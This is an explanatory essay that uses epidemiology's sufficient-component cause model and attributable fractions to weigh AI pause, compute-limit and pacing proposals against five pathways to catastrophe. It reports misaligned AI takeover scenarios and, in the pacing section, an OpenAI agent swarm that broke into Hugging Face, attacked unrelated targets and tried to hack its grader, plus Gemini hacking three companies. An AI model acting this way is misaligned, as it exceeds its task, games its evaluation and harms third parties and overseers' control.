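# Components shared by nearly every pathway to AI catastrophe

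## Sufficient causes, shared components and attributable fractions

An AI catastrophe is civilisation-scale harm that has artificial intelligence as one of its causes. Researchers have described many routes to such an outcome, from systems escaping human control to a terrorist using a model to help make a pathogen. The routes differ in who does the harm and why, but most share three components: frontier capability (the abilities of the most capable models at a given time), large-scale compute (the big clusters of specialised chips that companies use to train, test and run those models) and broad deployment (the use of a model by many people and institutions outside the company that built it).

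This overlap matters to the debate over whether to slow or stop AI development. If a component is part of every pathway, removing it blocks them all, even if nobody knows which pathway is the most dangerous. Advocates of a pause (an enforced halt to training models beyond a set level) or of limits on computing power can therefore claim that a single measure would remove nearly all of the risk. Epidemiologists have spent fifty years working out how to state causal claims like this one exactly.

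### Causes as sets of components

The model goes back to Kenneth Rothman's *Causes* (1976), a six-page paper written to connect philosophers' notions of cause with the basic quantities of epidemiology. It starts from the premise that most things people call causes do not produce their effect alone. Smoking causes lung cancer, but not in every smoker, so it must combine with something else, such as a genetic susceptibility or an earlier exposure.

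Rothman defined a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce the outcome. Each condition in the set is a component, and "minimal" means that the set would no longer be sufficient if any one component were removed. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates this with a light switch. Flipping the switch turns on the light only if the circuit has power, the wiring is sound and the bulb works. People single out the switch because it is usually the last condition to be met, and they forget the wiring until it fails.

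An outcome usually has several sufficient causes. The set of factors that leads to a heart attack may include smoking and oral contraceptives in a younger woman, and diabetes and high blood pressure in an older man. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019) use this example in *Types of causes* and add that one factor can belong to more than one set. They also note that the idea resembles the philosopher J. L. Mackie's "INUS conditions". Mackie held that what we ordinarily call a cause is an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect.

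A component that appears in several sufficient causes is a shared component, and one that appears in all of them is a necessary cause. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of tuberculosis. The tuberculosis bacterium is in every set of conditions that produces the disease, though it never produces the disease by itself. Crowded housing and alcohol can each contribute to a case, but only if the bacterium is present.

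The sufficient-cause model is attractive for prevention because blocking one component disables a sufficient cause, even if the others are unknown, and because the components can act at different times. Rothman and Greenland imagine a person whose old head injury has damaged their balance and who, many years later, falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are components of the same sufficient cause. Similarly, a company might train an AI model long before anyone uses it to do harm.

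### The attributable fraction

How much of an outcome depends on one component? The usual measure is the attributable fraction: the share of a risk, over a stated period, that would vanish if someone removed the component and changed nothing else. Write P(D) for the probability of the outcome during that period. Then

attributable fraction = [P(D) − P(D without the component)] / P(D)

Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines the second term as the risk among people who were never exposed to the factor. That works for smoking because non-smokers can be observed, but there is only one civilisation, so there is no control group without large AI models. For AI, we have to use the definition in *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI*, which is the risk that would remain after an intervention set the factor to some baseline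 value. Nobody can measure that risk for an AI catastrophe, so every such fraction depends on a judgement about how the catastrophe would come about.

One result needs no data at all. Suppose that component C belongs to every sufficient cause:

1. Without C, no sufficient cause can ever be complete, so P(D without C) = 0.
2. The attributable fraction is therefore [P(D) − 0] / P(D) = 1, or 100%.

P(D) cancels out, so a person who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and a person who puts it at 50% must arrive at the same fraction if they agree that C is in every pathway. This gives the argument unusually wide appeal, but it also means that the fraction does not indicate how large the risk is. The fraction also does not describe a real policy. Its definition assumes that C is removed completely, which few policies achieve, and it counts a harm as prevented even if the harm is only delayed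 past the end of the stated period.

The fractions for different components overlap, and it is easy to go wrong here. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year):

| | Does not drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 1 | 3 |
| Smoker | 4 | 12 |

People who both smoke and drink have a rate of 12. If the differences in the table reflect real causal effects, their rate would have been 3 if they had drunk but not smoked, and 4 if they had smoked but not drunk. Smoking would then account for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%, and alcohol for 8 of every 12, or 67%.

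The percentages add up to 142% because some cases are counted under both habits. Assuming that nobody falls ill through two sufficient causes at once, 1 of the 12 cases would have happened without either habit, 3 need smoking but not alcohol (4 minus 1), and 2 need alcohol but not smoking (3 minus 1). The remaining 6 need both habits, so giving up either one would prevent them. Giving up smoking would therefore prevent 3 + 6 cases, and giving up alcohol would prevent 2 + 6. Giving up both would prevent 11 of the 12, or 92%.

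The sum of attributable fractions has no upper limit. Rothman and Greenland mention certain strains of fowl that develop yellow shanks only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. The trait is 100% attributable to genes and 100% attributable to diet, for a total of 200%, and an outcome with ten necessary components would reach 1,000%. In the 1970s, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most of the 100%, leaving too little for occupations. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because a single cancer can have both an occupational and a dietary cause. Likewise, even if 80% of the risk from AI depends on computing power, another component could still account for all of the risk.

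### Five pathways to catastrophe

For AI, a sufficient cause is a pathway, meaning one complete set of conditions that ends in catastrophe. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) in effect maps one such set in detail. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted outcome and works down through AND and OR gates to the combinations of events that could produce it. The outcome here is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that has improved itself beyond human control. It requires all six of the following conditions: such self-improvement is possible; humans build the initial system; containment fails; human attempts to give the system safe goals fail; the system does not make its own goals safe; and nothing deters it from acting on them. Each condition is a component with an attributable fraction of 100% for this pathway,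 whatever its importance in other pathways.

Other pathways have different components. Five of them recur in the argument over pauses and compute limits:

- In a takeover by misaligned AI, systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and take control away from humanity, which Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider the default result of building superintelligence soon.
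- In a seizure of power by insiders, a small group in a company or government uses the most capable models, which it already controls, to take over a state and keep it.
- In an engineered pandemic, people use AI to help them make and release a pathogen, whether from malice or by recklessness.
- In a slow loss of human influence, institutions come to depend on AI until people can no longer steer them, a process that *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues could run its course without any single transformative advance.
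- In an accident or war through existing systems, AI of a kind already in use disrupts critical infrastructure or feeds a military escalation, two of the dangers that *Dark Speculation* (2025) lists.

Other categories are possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts biological risks under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and threats to human autonomy under systemic risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats concentration of power as a systemic risk, whereas Barnett and Scher speak of authoritarian power grabs and permanent lock-in.

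The pathways also overlap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a takeover scenario in which a superintelligent system creates bioweapons and builds drones, which could count as either a takeover or an engineered pandemic. Counting it as both would inflate the total, so a sensible rule is to classify an attack by who is behind it. A pathogen that a misaligned system releases on its own initiative belongs to takeover, and the pandemic pathway covers human misuse and recklessness.

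Addressing a shared component can reduce the risk from several pathways, while some remedies work on only one. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), solving the technical alignment problem and applying the solution in every frontier system would by itself eliminate only the danger of takeover by misaligned AI. Other dangers, such as preventive war and catastrophic misuse, do not depend on the AI being misaligned. Aligned AI might help with those dangers but would not eliminate them.

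### A worked example with invented numbers

Nobody has good enough estimates to say how large the attributable fractions for capability, compute and deployment are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that researchers disagree about both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values of the key parameters. Every number in the table below is therefore invented to show how the arithmetic works and is not evidence about the world.

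Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe over some period is 20%, so that 20 of 100 equally likely futures contain one. Each of those 20 futures counts as one percentage point of risk and belongs to only one pathway.

| Pathway (all figures invented) | Points of risk | Points that need frontier capability | Points that need large-scale compute | Points that need broad deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
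| Takeover by misaligned AI | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Seizure of power by insiders | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Engineered pandemic | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slow loss of human influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Accident or war through existing systems | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 16 | 11 |
| Attributable fraction | | 90% | 80% | 55% |

Without frontier capability, 18 of the 20 catastrophes do not happen and the risk falls from 20% to 2%. The attributable fraction is therefore (20 − 2) / 20, or 90%. Without large-scale compute the risk falls to 4%, and without broad deployment to 9%.

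The entries are guesses about mechanism. Insiders can use a model that is never released, so their row has a zero under deployment. In one of the three pandemic futures, an older model gives enough help, so the pandemic row has a 2 under frontier capability. Strictly speaking, a row like this combines at least two sufficient causes, one that includes frontier capability and one that does not.

The three fractions add up to 225% because the average catastrophe in the table needs 2.25 of the three components. Removing more components does not reduce risk proportionately. Removing frontier capability alone prevents 90% of the catastrophes, and removing all three components prevents 95% (19 out of 20). Removing broad deployment alone prevents 55%, but removing it after frontier capability adds only 5 percentage points, because the only remaining catastrophe it would prevent is the pandemic that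 an older model makes possible.

An analyst who wants the shares to total 100% can divide the credit among the factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could enter. The paper then normalises the results so that their absolute values sum to 100%. In the insider row, all three points need both frontier capability and compute, so the method would give each component 1.5 points. This divides the credit fairly, but it is a poor guide to prevention because removing either component would prevent all three catastrophes. Shapley values are also no more stable than attributable fractions. In the paper's cyberattack models, the same factor was often crucial in one model and insignificant or even detrimental in another.

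The percentages also depend heavily on the rows that do not involve the component. If the invented figure for accident or war rises from 1 point to 10, the total risk becomes 29 points. Frontier capability still accounts for 18 of them, but its attributable fraction drops from 90% to 62%. Rothman and Greenland make the related point that the strength of a factor in disease depends on how common its partner components are in the population. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can cause intellectual disability, requires both certain genes and a diet high in the amino acid phenylalanine. Nearly everyone eats such a diet, so the disorder looks wholly genetic, yet doctors prevent the disability by changing what the patient eats. Capability may look decisive for much the same reason when chips and customers are plentiful.

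A more serious weakness is the assumption that each catastrophe belongs to only one pathway. *Sufficient component cause simulations* explains that the first sufficient cause to be completed is responsible for the outcome, but others may also be complete by the time anyone looks. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, uses the standard label "doomed" for people who would have fallen ill with or without the exposure. Futures can be doomed in the same sense. Suppose that in 4 of the 10 takeover futures, a war through existing systems would have followed later in the period if the takeover had not come first. Removing frontier capability would then prevent 14 catastrophes instead of 18, and its attributable fraction would be 70%. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly caution that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk of one pathway, but a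 claim about overall risk requires checking the alternative routes.

Removing a component that is in every pathway would prevent every catastrophe, however much the pathways overlap, because any other pathway to catastrophe would need that component too. If pathways with the component account for only 90% of the risk, removing it may reduce the risk by less than 90%, because the remaining pathways may then cause catastrophes that the others would have caused first.

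## The case for stopping frontier development

Suppose the world faces two pathways to catastrophe, a takeover by misaligned AI and a pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help. Each has a 50% chance of happening over some period, independently of the other. Four outcomes are then equally likely: neither disaster, only the takeover, only the pandemic, or both. Three of the four are catastrophic, so the total risk is 75%.

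If researchers solve alignment perfectly, the takeover pathway closes, but the risk falls only to 50% because the pandemic still happens in the future where both disasters would have occurred. But if both pathways depend on models more capable than any that exist today, and governments prevent everyone from building such models, the risk falls to zero.

When two disasters would each doom the same future, preventing only one does not save it. Philosophers call this redundant causation. Disarming one member of a firing squad does not save the prisoner, but wetting the squad's gunpowder does, because every rifle needs it dry. In the example, closing either pathway alone removes 25 of the 75 percentage points of risk, or a third. The two shares add up to only 67% because futures in which both disasters would occur count towards neither.

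Piecemeal solutions look worse as the list of pathways grows. Five independent pathways with a 20% chance each give a total risk of about 67%. Closing one of them completely lowers the total to 59%, and closing four still leaves 20%. More than half of the reduction in risk comes from closing the last two.

Treating the two disasters as independent is convenient, but dropping that assumption probably strengthens the case for a halt. If the same models make both disasters possible, the two threats will tend to arise together. In the extreme case where they always do, the total risk is 50%, and solving alignment alone does not reduce it.

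A halt could reduce risk more than a perfect solution to alignment even if the halt might fail. If it holds with probability h, and a failed halt leaves the risk at 75%, the remaining risk is 75% × (1 − h). This is lower than the 50% that remains after alignment is solved whenever h exceeds one third.

### MIRI's argument for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, argues for stopping frontier development. Barnett and Scher, of its technical governance team, name four dangers: loss of control, misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in, in which a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent. They want the world to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand, and eventually to use it. The resulting "Halt" would be a global moratorium on developing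 and deploying frontier systems until the field had good reason to believe that it could continue without risking catastrophe. They think this might take decades of research.

Advocates of a halt argue that nobody knows how to steer the systems companies are trying to build, which could lead to a loss of control. They also worry about misuse. They expect companies to release highly capable models openly if governments do little, and they doubt that defences would keep up, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. They argue that war becomes more likely when a country sees a rival nearing a decisive military advantage, because it then has a reason to sabotage that rival. A government that won such a race might then use its AI to rule permanently. A worldwide halt would prevent the models central to all four dangers from being built.

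Barnett and Scher compare the Halt with three alternatives. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. A Light-Touch world resembles the present one, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. Under a Threat of Sabotage, countries hold one another back by threatening to attack rival AI projects. They rate the risks as follows:

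| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are two people's judgements and don't include probabilities. The Halt is the only scenario without a "High", and the only one with a "Low" for either loss of control or war. Its rating for misuse is no better than that of the National Project or the Threat of Sabotage, and its rating for lock-in is no better than that of the Light-Touch world. So MIRI's own researchers do not expect a halt to bring all four dangers close to zero.

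Members of the same team have also worked out what a halt would forbid. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main rule depends on training compute, which they count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations):

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
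- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

The upper limit would ban new training runs as large as those for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP), and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they consider a limit that is too high far more harmful than one that is too low.

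The draft would also have coalition governments locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips in these facilities were running existing models or training new ones. The draft would restrict some research as well, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more compute.

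People could keep using the models they already have. In the causal model, the agreement therefore freezes frontier capability at its level when the halt begins, rather than removing it. Any catastrophe that requires only existing models remains possible. That matters little for takeover if, as MIRI believes, the danger comes from systems far beyond present ones, but it matters more for misuse, because a terrorist may not need a new model.

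MIRI can accept this because it does not weigh the dangers equally. Scher and colleagues write that humanity could probably survive catastrophes caused by using AI as a tool, such as wars, cyberattacks or novel pathogens, whereas a takeover would be irreversible. They consider a halt the only acceptable response to the danger of takeover and a useful response to the other dangers. They add that people who do not worry about misalignment may support a halt for the other reasons, so the shared component also helps to build a coalition.

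The argument does not require a high estimate of the risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance intolerable, since the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

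### Plan A: a slowdown with two pauses

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, became widely known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the group thinks governments should do instead. In the new scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will follow it.

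Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, accepts that description only in part. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview, he explains that development stops completely on two occasions and continues slowly in between:

1. In 2029 the two governments declare where their AI chips are. All new training stops for about six months while they set up the means of checking on each other.
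2. Training resumes under a ban on "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems automate AI research and improve themselves very quickly. Companies publish how they train their models, though not the trained weights. Both countries raise a ceiling on capability at the same rate.
3. In the mid-2030s AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession, and development stops again until researchers have solved alignment. In the scenario that takes until about 2040, but the pause could continue indefinitely.

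The later pause is set at expert-level AI for two reasons. Kokotajlo thinks such systems are weak enough to control by fairly ordinary methods, such as having models from different companies monitor one another while teams of testers try to defeat the safeguards. They are also strong enough to help with alignment, and huge numbers of them, perhaps thinking a hundred times faster than people, would work on it during the pause. He doubts that human researchers could finish that work in a decade without them.

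Plan A holds back only one of the three components, capability. It lets companies keep building data centres and selling AI services, and it aims to give many firms and countries access to comparable systems. Most people would not experience it as a slowdown, since in its scenario the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33 and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

If compute kept growing under the deal and the deal collapsed after several years, the race would resume with far more chips, and companies might make in a month the progress that would once have taken them a year. Under the proposal, each side would therefore be able to destroy the other's new data centres. Chips could be designed to stop working unless they received regular codes from the rival country. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its new ones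 in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a world war.

Kokotajlo lists five problems and relies on a slowdown to address three of them. It gives researchers time to prevent a loss of control. It makes a concentration of power less likely, because a company with a six-month lead cannot turn it into an overwhelming advantage. It also gives great powers less reason to fight if they can expect to catch up. For mass unemployment, however, he relies mainly on a "citizens' dividend" paid to everyone, and for terrorism on better defences and on models that refuse dangerous requests. He admits that his answer on terrorism is the least satisfying. This difference between the problems is what the causal model would predict, since AI that matches the best human experts can already replace workers or help a terrorist.

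### Why not stop for good?

*AI 2040* also considers a stricter option than Plan A, called Plan S for "shut it all down". Existing models would stay in use, but nobody could create new ones. The paper's main objection is that no such agreement would last. It points to the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which fell apart after thirty years. If a ban on AI development also fell apart, the race would begin again, possibly at a much worse moment. *AI 2040* therefore favors approaching superintelligence while an agreement still holds.

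Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, gives further reasons to limit any delay in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The longer everyone else waits, the more time a hidden project has to succeed. Chips and algorithms also improve. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, inspectors can't be sure of finding every offender, and Alexander fears that preventing this progress altogether could require authoritarian measures. A long delay also prolongs other dangers that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Alexander thinks these considerations allow for a delay of a decade or two, or perhaps several decades, but not centuries.

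The AI Futures Project does not think the choice between Plan S and Plan A is obvious. According to its test, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Plan S is better if the deal is stable and building more capable AI early on would be dangerous or do little for safety. Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and more capable AI can safely speed up the research. The project leans towards Plan A because it thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that such agreements could last for decades.

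The dispute is therefore narrower than the names suggest. Plan A says that the best versions of Plan S would also let development resume after several years, and MIRI wants its halt to end when researchers can build superintelligence safely. They disagree about how capable AI should become during the wait. MIRI would stop before AI can automate AI research, while Plan A relies on AI that can do that, under tight control, to finish the safety work.

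### How much risk the plans leave

None of these groups claims that its plan would remove nearly all the risk of AI catastrophe from every cause. Scher and colleagues come closest, but only for superintelligence. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent its development if governments adopted it today. If they are right, the agreement would nearly eliminate the risk of takeover by a superintelligent system for as long as it works. They give no percentage, and they warn that new methods of building AI could make the agreement less effective.

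Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks five levels of effort by the political will they require. Plan A, which is separate from the AI Futures Project's Plan A, assumes strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company has only its lead over rivals, which is two to nine months. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does the work with limited computing power, and under Plan E there is almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimates the remaining risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

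Moving from Plan E to Plan A would thus eliminate about 91% of the takeover risk, since (75 − 7) / 75 ≈ 0.91. This figure does not include the risk of terrorism, war or a seizure of power by insiders, so it falls short of showing the near-total reduction that advocates of a halt promise. The remaining 7% chance of losing control of the world is also very large by the standards of any other industry. Greenblatt thinks that most effort should go into Plans C and D rather than Plan A. Under Plans C and D, much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

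Kokotajlo's estimate is higher and covers more. 80,000 Hours reports that he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts Plan A, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He still prefers Plan A to the alternatives he has examined, because he thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn against humanity under present conditions. If the risk of catastrophe is now at least 50%, Plan A would cut it by at least 70%.

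Neither man's figures isolate the effect of removing a component. Both men describe plans in which somebody eventually builds very powerful AI after years of preparation, so the 7% and the 15% include the danger of building it. Besides the halt, those years include money for safety research, closer supervision of companies, and a slower approach to superintelligence, so Greenblatt's 7% does not estimate the risk under a halt alone. A government that stopped development for ten years, did nothing else and then let the race resume might face almost no takeover risk during the halt and nearly the original risk afterwards.

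The AI Futures Project has some evidence on this point from war games in which participants play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. About ten of the roughly one hundred games it has run began with the United States and China already willing to attempt something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But Kokotajlo recalls a recent game in which the players restricted computing power without requiring companies to reveal their research. The players made little progress on alignment in several years, partly because few people could work with the AI systems. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. He thinks something similar happened in about two games. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

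These games cannot show how often a real halt would fail, since the person playing the AI often decides whether it is aligned. But they help explain why Kokotajlo ranks openness about research second only to avoiding an intelligence explosion. In the game that ended in takeover, the players had gained several years but accomplished little by the time the restrictions ended.

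## The case for pacing or adapting instead of stopping

A delay reduces risk only if people use it well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks researchers now could do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. He favors pacing, which means slowing frontier development through rules, tests and waiting periods while training continues, but he opposes a pause.

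### Amodei's plan for pacing

Two developments persuaded Amodei in 2026 that progress had become too fast. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Then, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed some of their own for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

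In the causal model, such a disaster needs both capability and misalignment. MIRI would withhold the capability, while Amodei wants to fix the misalignment before the capability arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. Barrett and Baum's fault tree supports this logic, at least for takeover, because successfully containing the AI or giving it safe goals would block that pathway as surely as withholding capability would.

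The November essay proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

| Principle | What the law would do | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess the risks when they start training a frontier model, start using it internally or release it, and disclose serious incidents | Developers' ignorance of the danger |
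| Testing and auditing | Have public agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and let the authorities block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable | Capability or deployment, depending on what the authorities block |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent experts nearly the same access as employees | Hidden or overlooked failures inside companies |
| Waiting period | Bar a much more capable model from helping to improve its successor for about 60 to 90 days, with extensions if the regulator wants them | The speed at which capability grows |
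| Safety standards tied to capability | Let the authorities block training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level without meeting the standard for that level | Capability and deployment, until the model meets the standard |

None of the five directly limits compute. Amodei does favour limiting China's compute by restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment there, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

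The waiting period is the most novel of the five. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. The more the new model would have sped up research, the more the wait slows AI development. Suppose the wait lasts w days, and researchers with only older models work at a fraction r of the speed they would reach with the new one. During the wait, they complete work that would have taken r × w days with the new model, so the next model arrives w × (1 − r) days late.

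METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that AI help had made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Suppose, generously, that a single new model doubled the pace of research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay the next model by 30 to 45 days. If the new model made research ten times faster, the delay would be 54 to 81 days. The rule would therefore cause little delay in ordinary times and the most in an intelligence explosion. It would also limit how often one model could help build a better one, to about six times a year with a 60-day wait or four with a 90-day wait. It would not limit the size of each improvement, so the plan also needs safety standards tied to capability.

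Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. It delayed the start of its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Smaller research projects continue. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models but has kept updating its existing lines.

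The company is also testing its own waiting period, but for only 14 days. During that time, once researchers have judged a new model safe to use internally, they may use it for safety and security work but not to make the next generation more capable. On the same generous assumption as before, this would delay the next model by a week. Reuters attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure from investors and competition. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

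One company can't remove a component by delaying if its rivals also supply it. Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, job candidates and customers reward the company for it, and competitors copy it. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal that targets capability more directly. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), its two principles are that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The limits could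 rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

They doubt that alignment is enough. In a passage quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, they warn that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If they are right, limiting capability would help against the slow loss of human influence as well as against takeover, because that loss can happen even if no AI system has hostile goals.

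They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own figures on internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal doesn't specify what the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on standards among themselves, while Amodei wants a law.

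An enforced limit of this kind would be a pause for every model above it. MIRI's draft treaty has the same form and specifies the limit. Until Altman and Brockman specify theirs, nobody can calculate how much risk their plan would remove.

### Why they reject a general pause

In the November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Altman takes a similar position in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, where he distinguishes pacing from stopping and warns against both losing human control and concentrating extraordinary power in a few hands. He wants a middle path on which no single country or company gains outsized power. A pause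 that bound only the careful companies would make that harder to achieve.

Only Amodei's first reason depends on who joins the pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspects he would not. Mowshowitz also says that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would find out if it is not.

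That second complaint seems more serious. A promise to stop is only as reliable as the tests that would trigger it, and companies have been slow to notice or disclose dangerous behaviour. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google revealed only after a newspaper inquiry in September 2026 that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies in May. Evaluators inside the companies might shorten such delays, but they can't report a failure that no existing test detects.

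### Adaptation and resilience

Some researchers think both camps pay too much attention to frontier models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The three researchers would then ask how to make the trials faster.

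Kapoor and colleagues observe that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics both expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, which is why those critics concentrate on slowing capability. Kapoor and colleagues prefer a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected of these and want to make it central. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on restricting access to them.

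Resilience fits the causal model surprisingly well. A pathogen causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe only if it spreads faster than people can contain it, and a cyberattack does so only if power grids and hospitals can't recover in time. Society's failure to withstand the harm is therefore part of every pathway, so its attributable fraction is 100%. In the earlier example with invented numbers, removing frontier capability did not prevent an accident or war through existing systems, but sufficient resilience would.

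But the 100% follows from the definition of a catastrophe and does not show that any particular defence would work. In that example, defences would have to stop 18 of the 20 catastrophes to do as well as removing frontier capability. Even if they stopped all ten that do not involve a takeover, they would still have to stop eight of the ten takeovers. Few people would expect better hospitals and backup systems to stop that many takeovers by an AI far more capable than its opponents.

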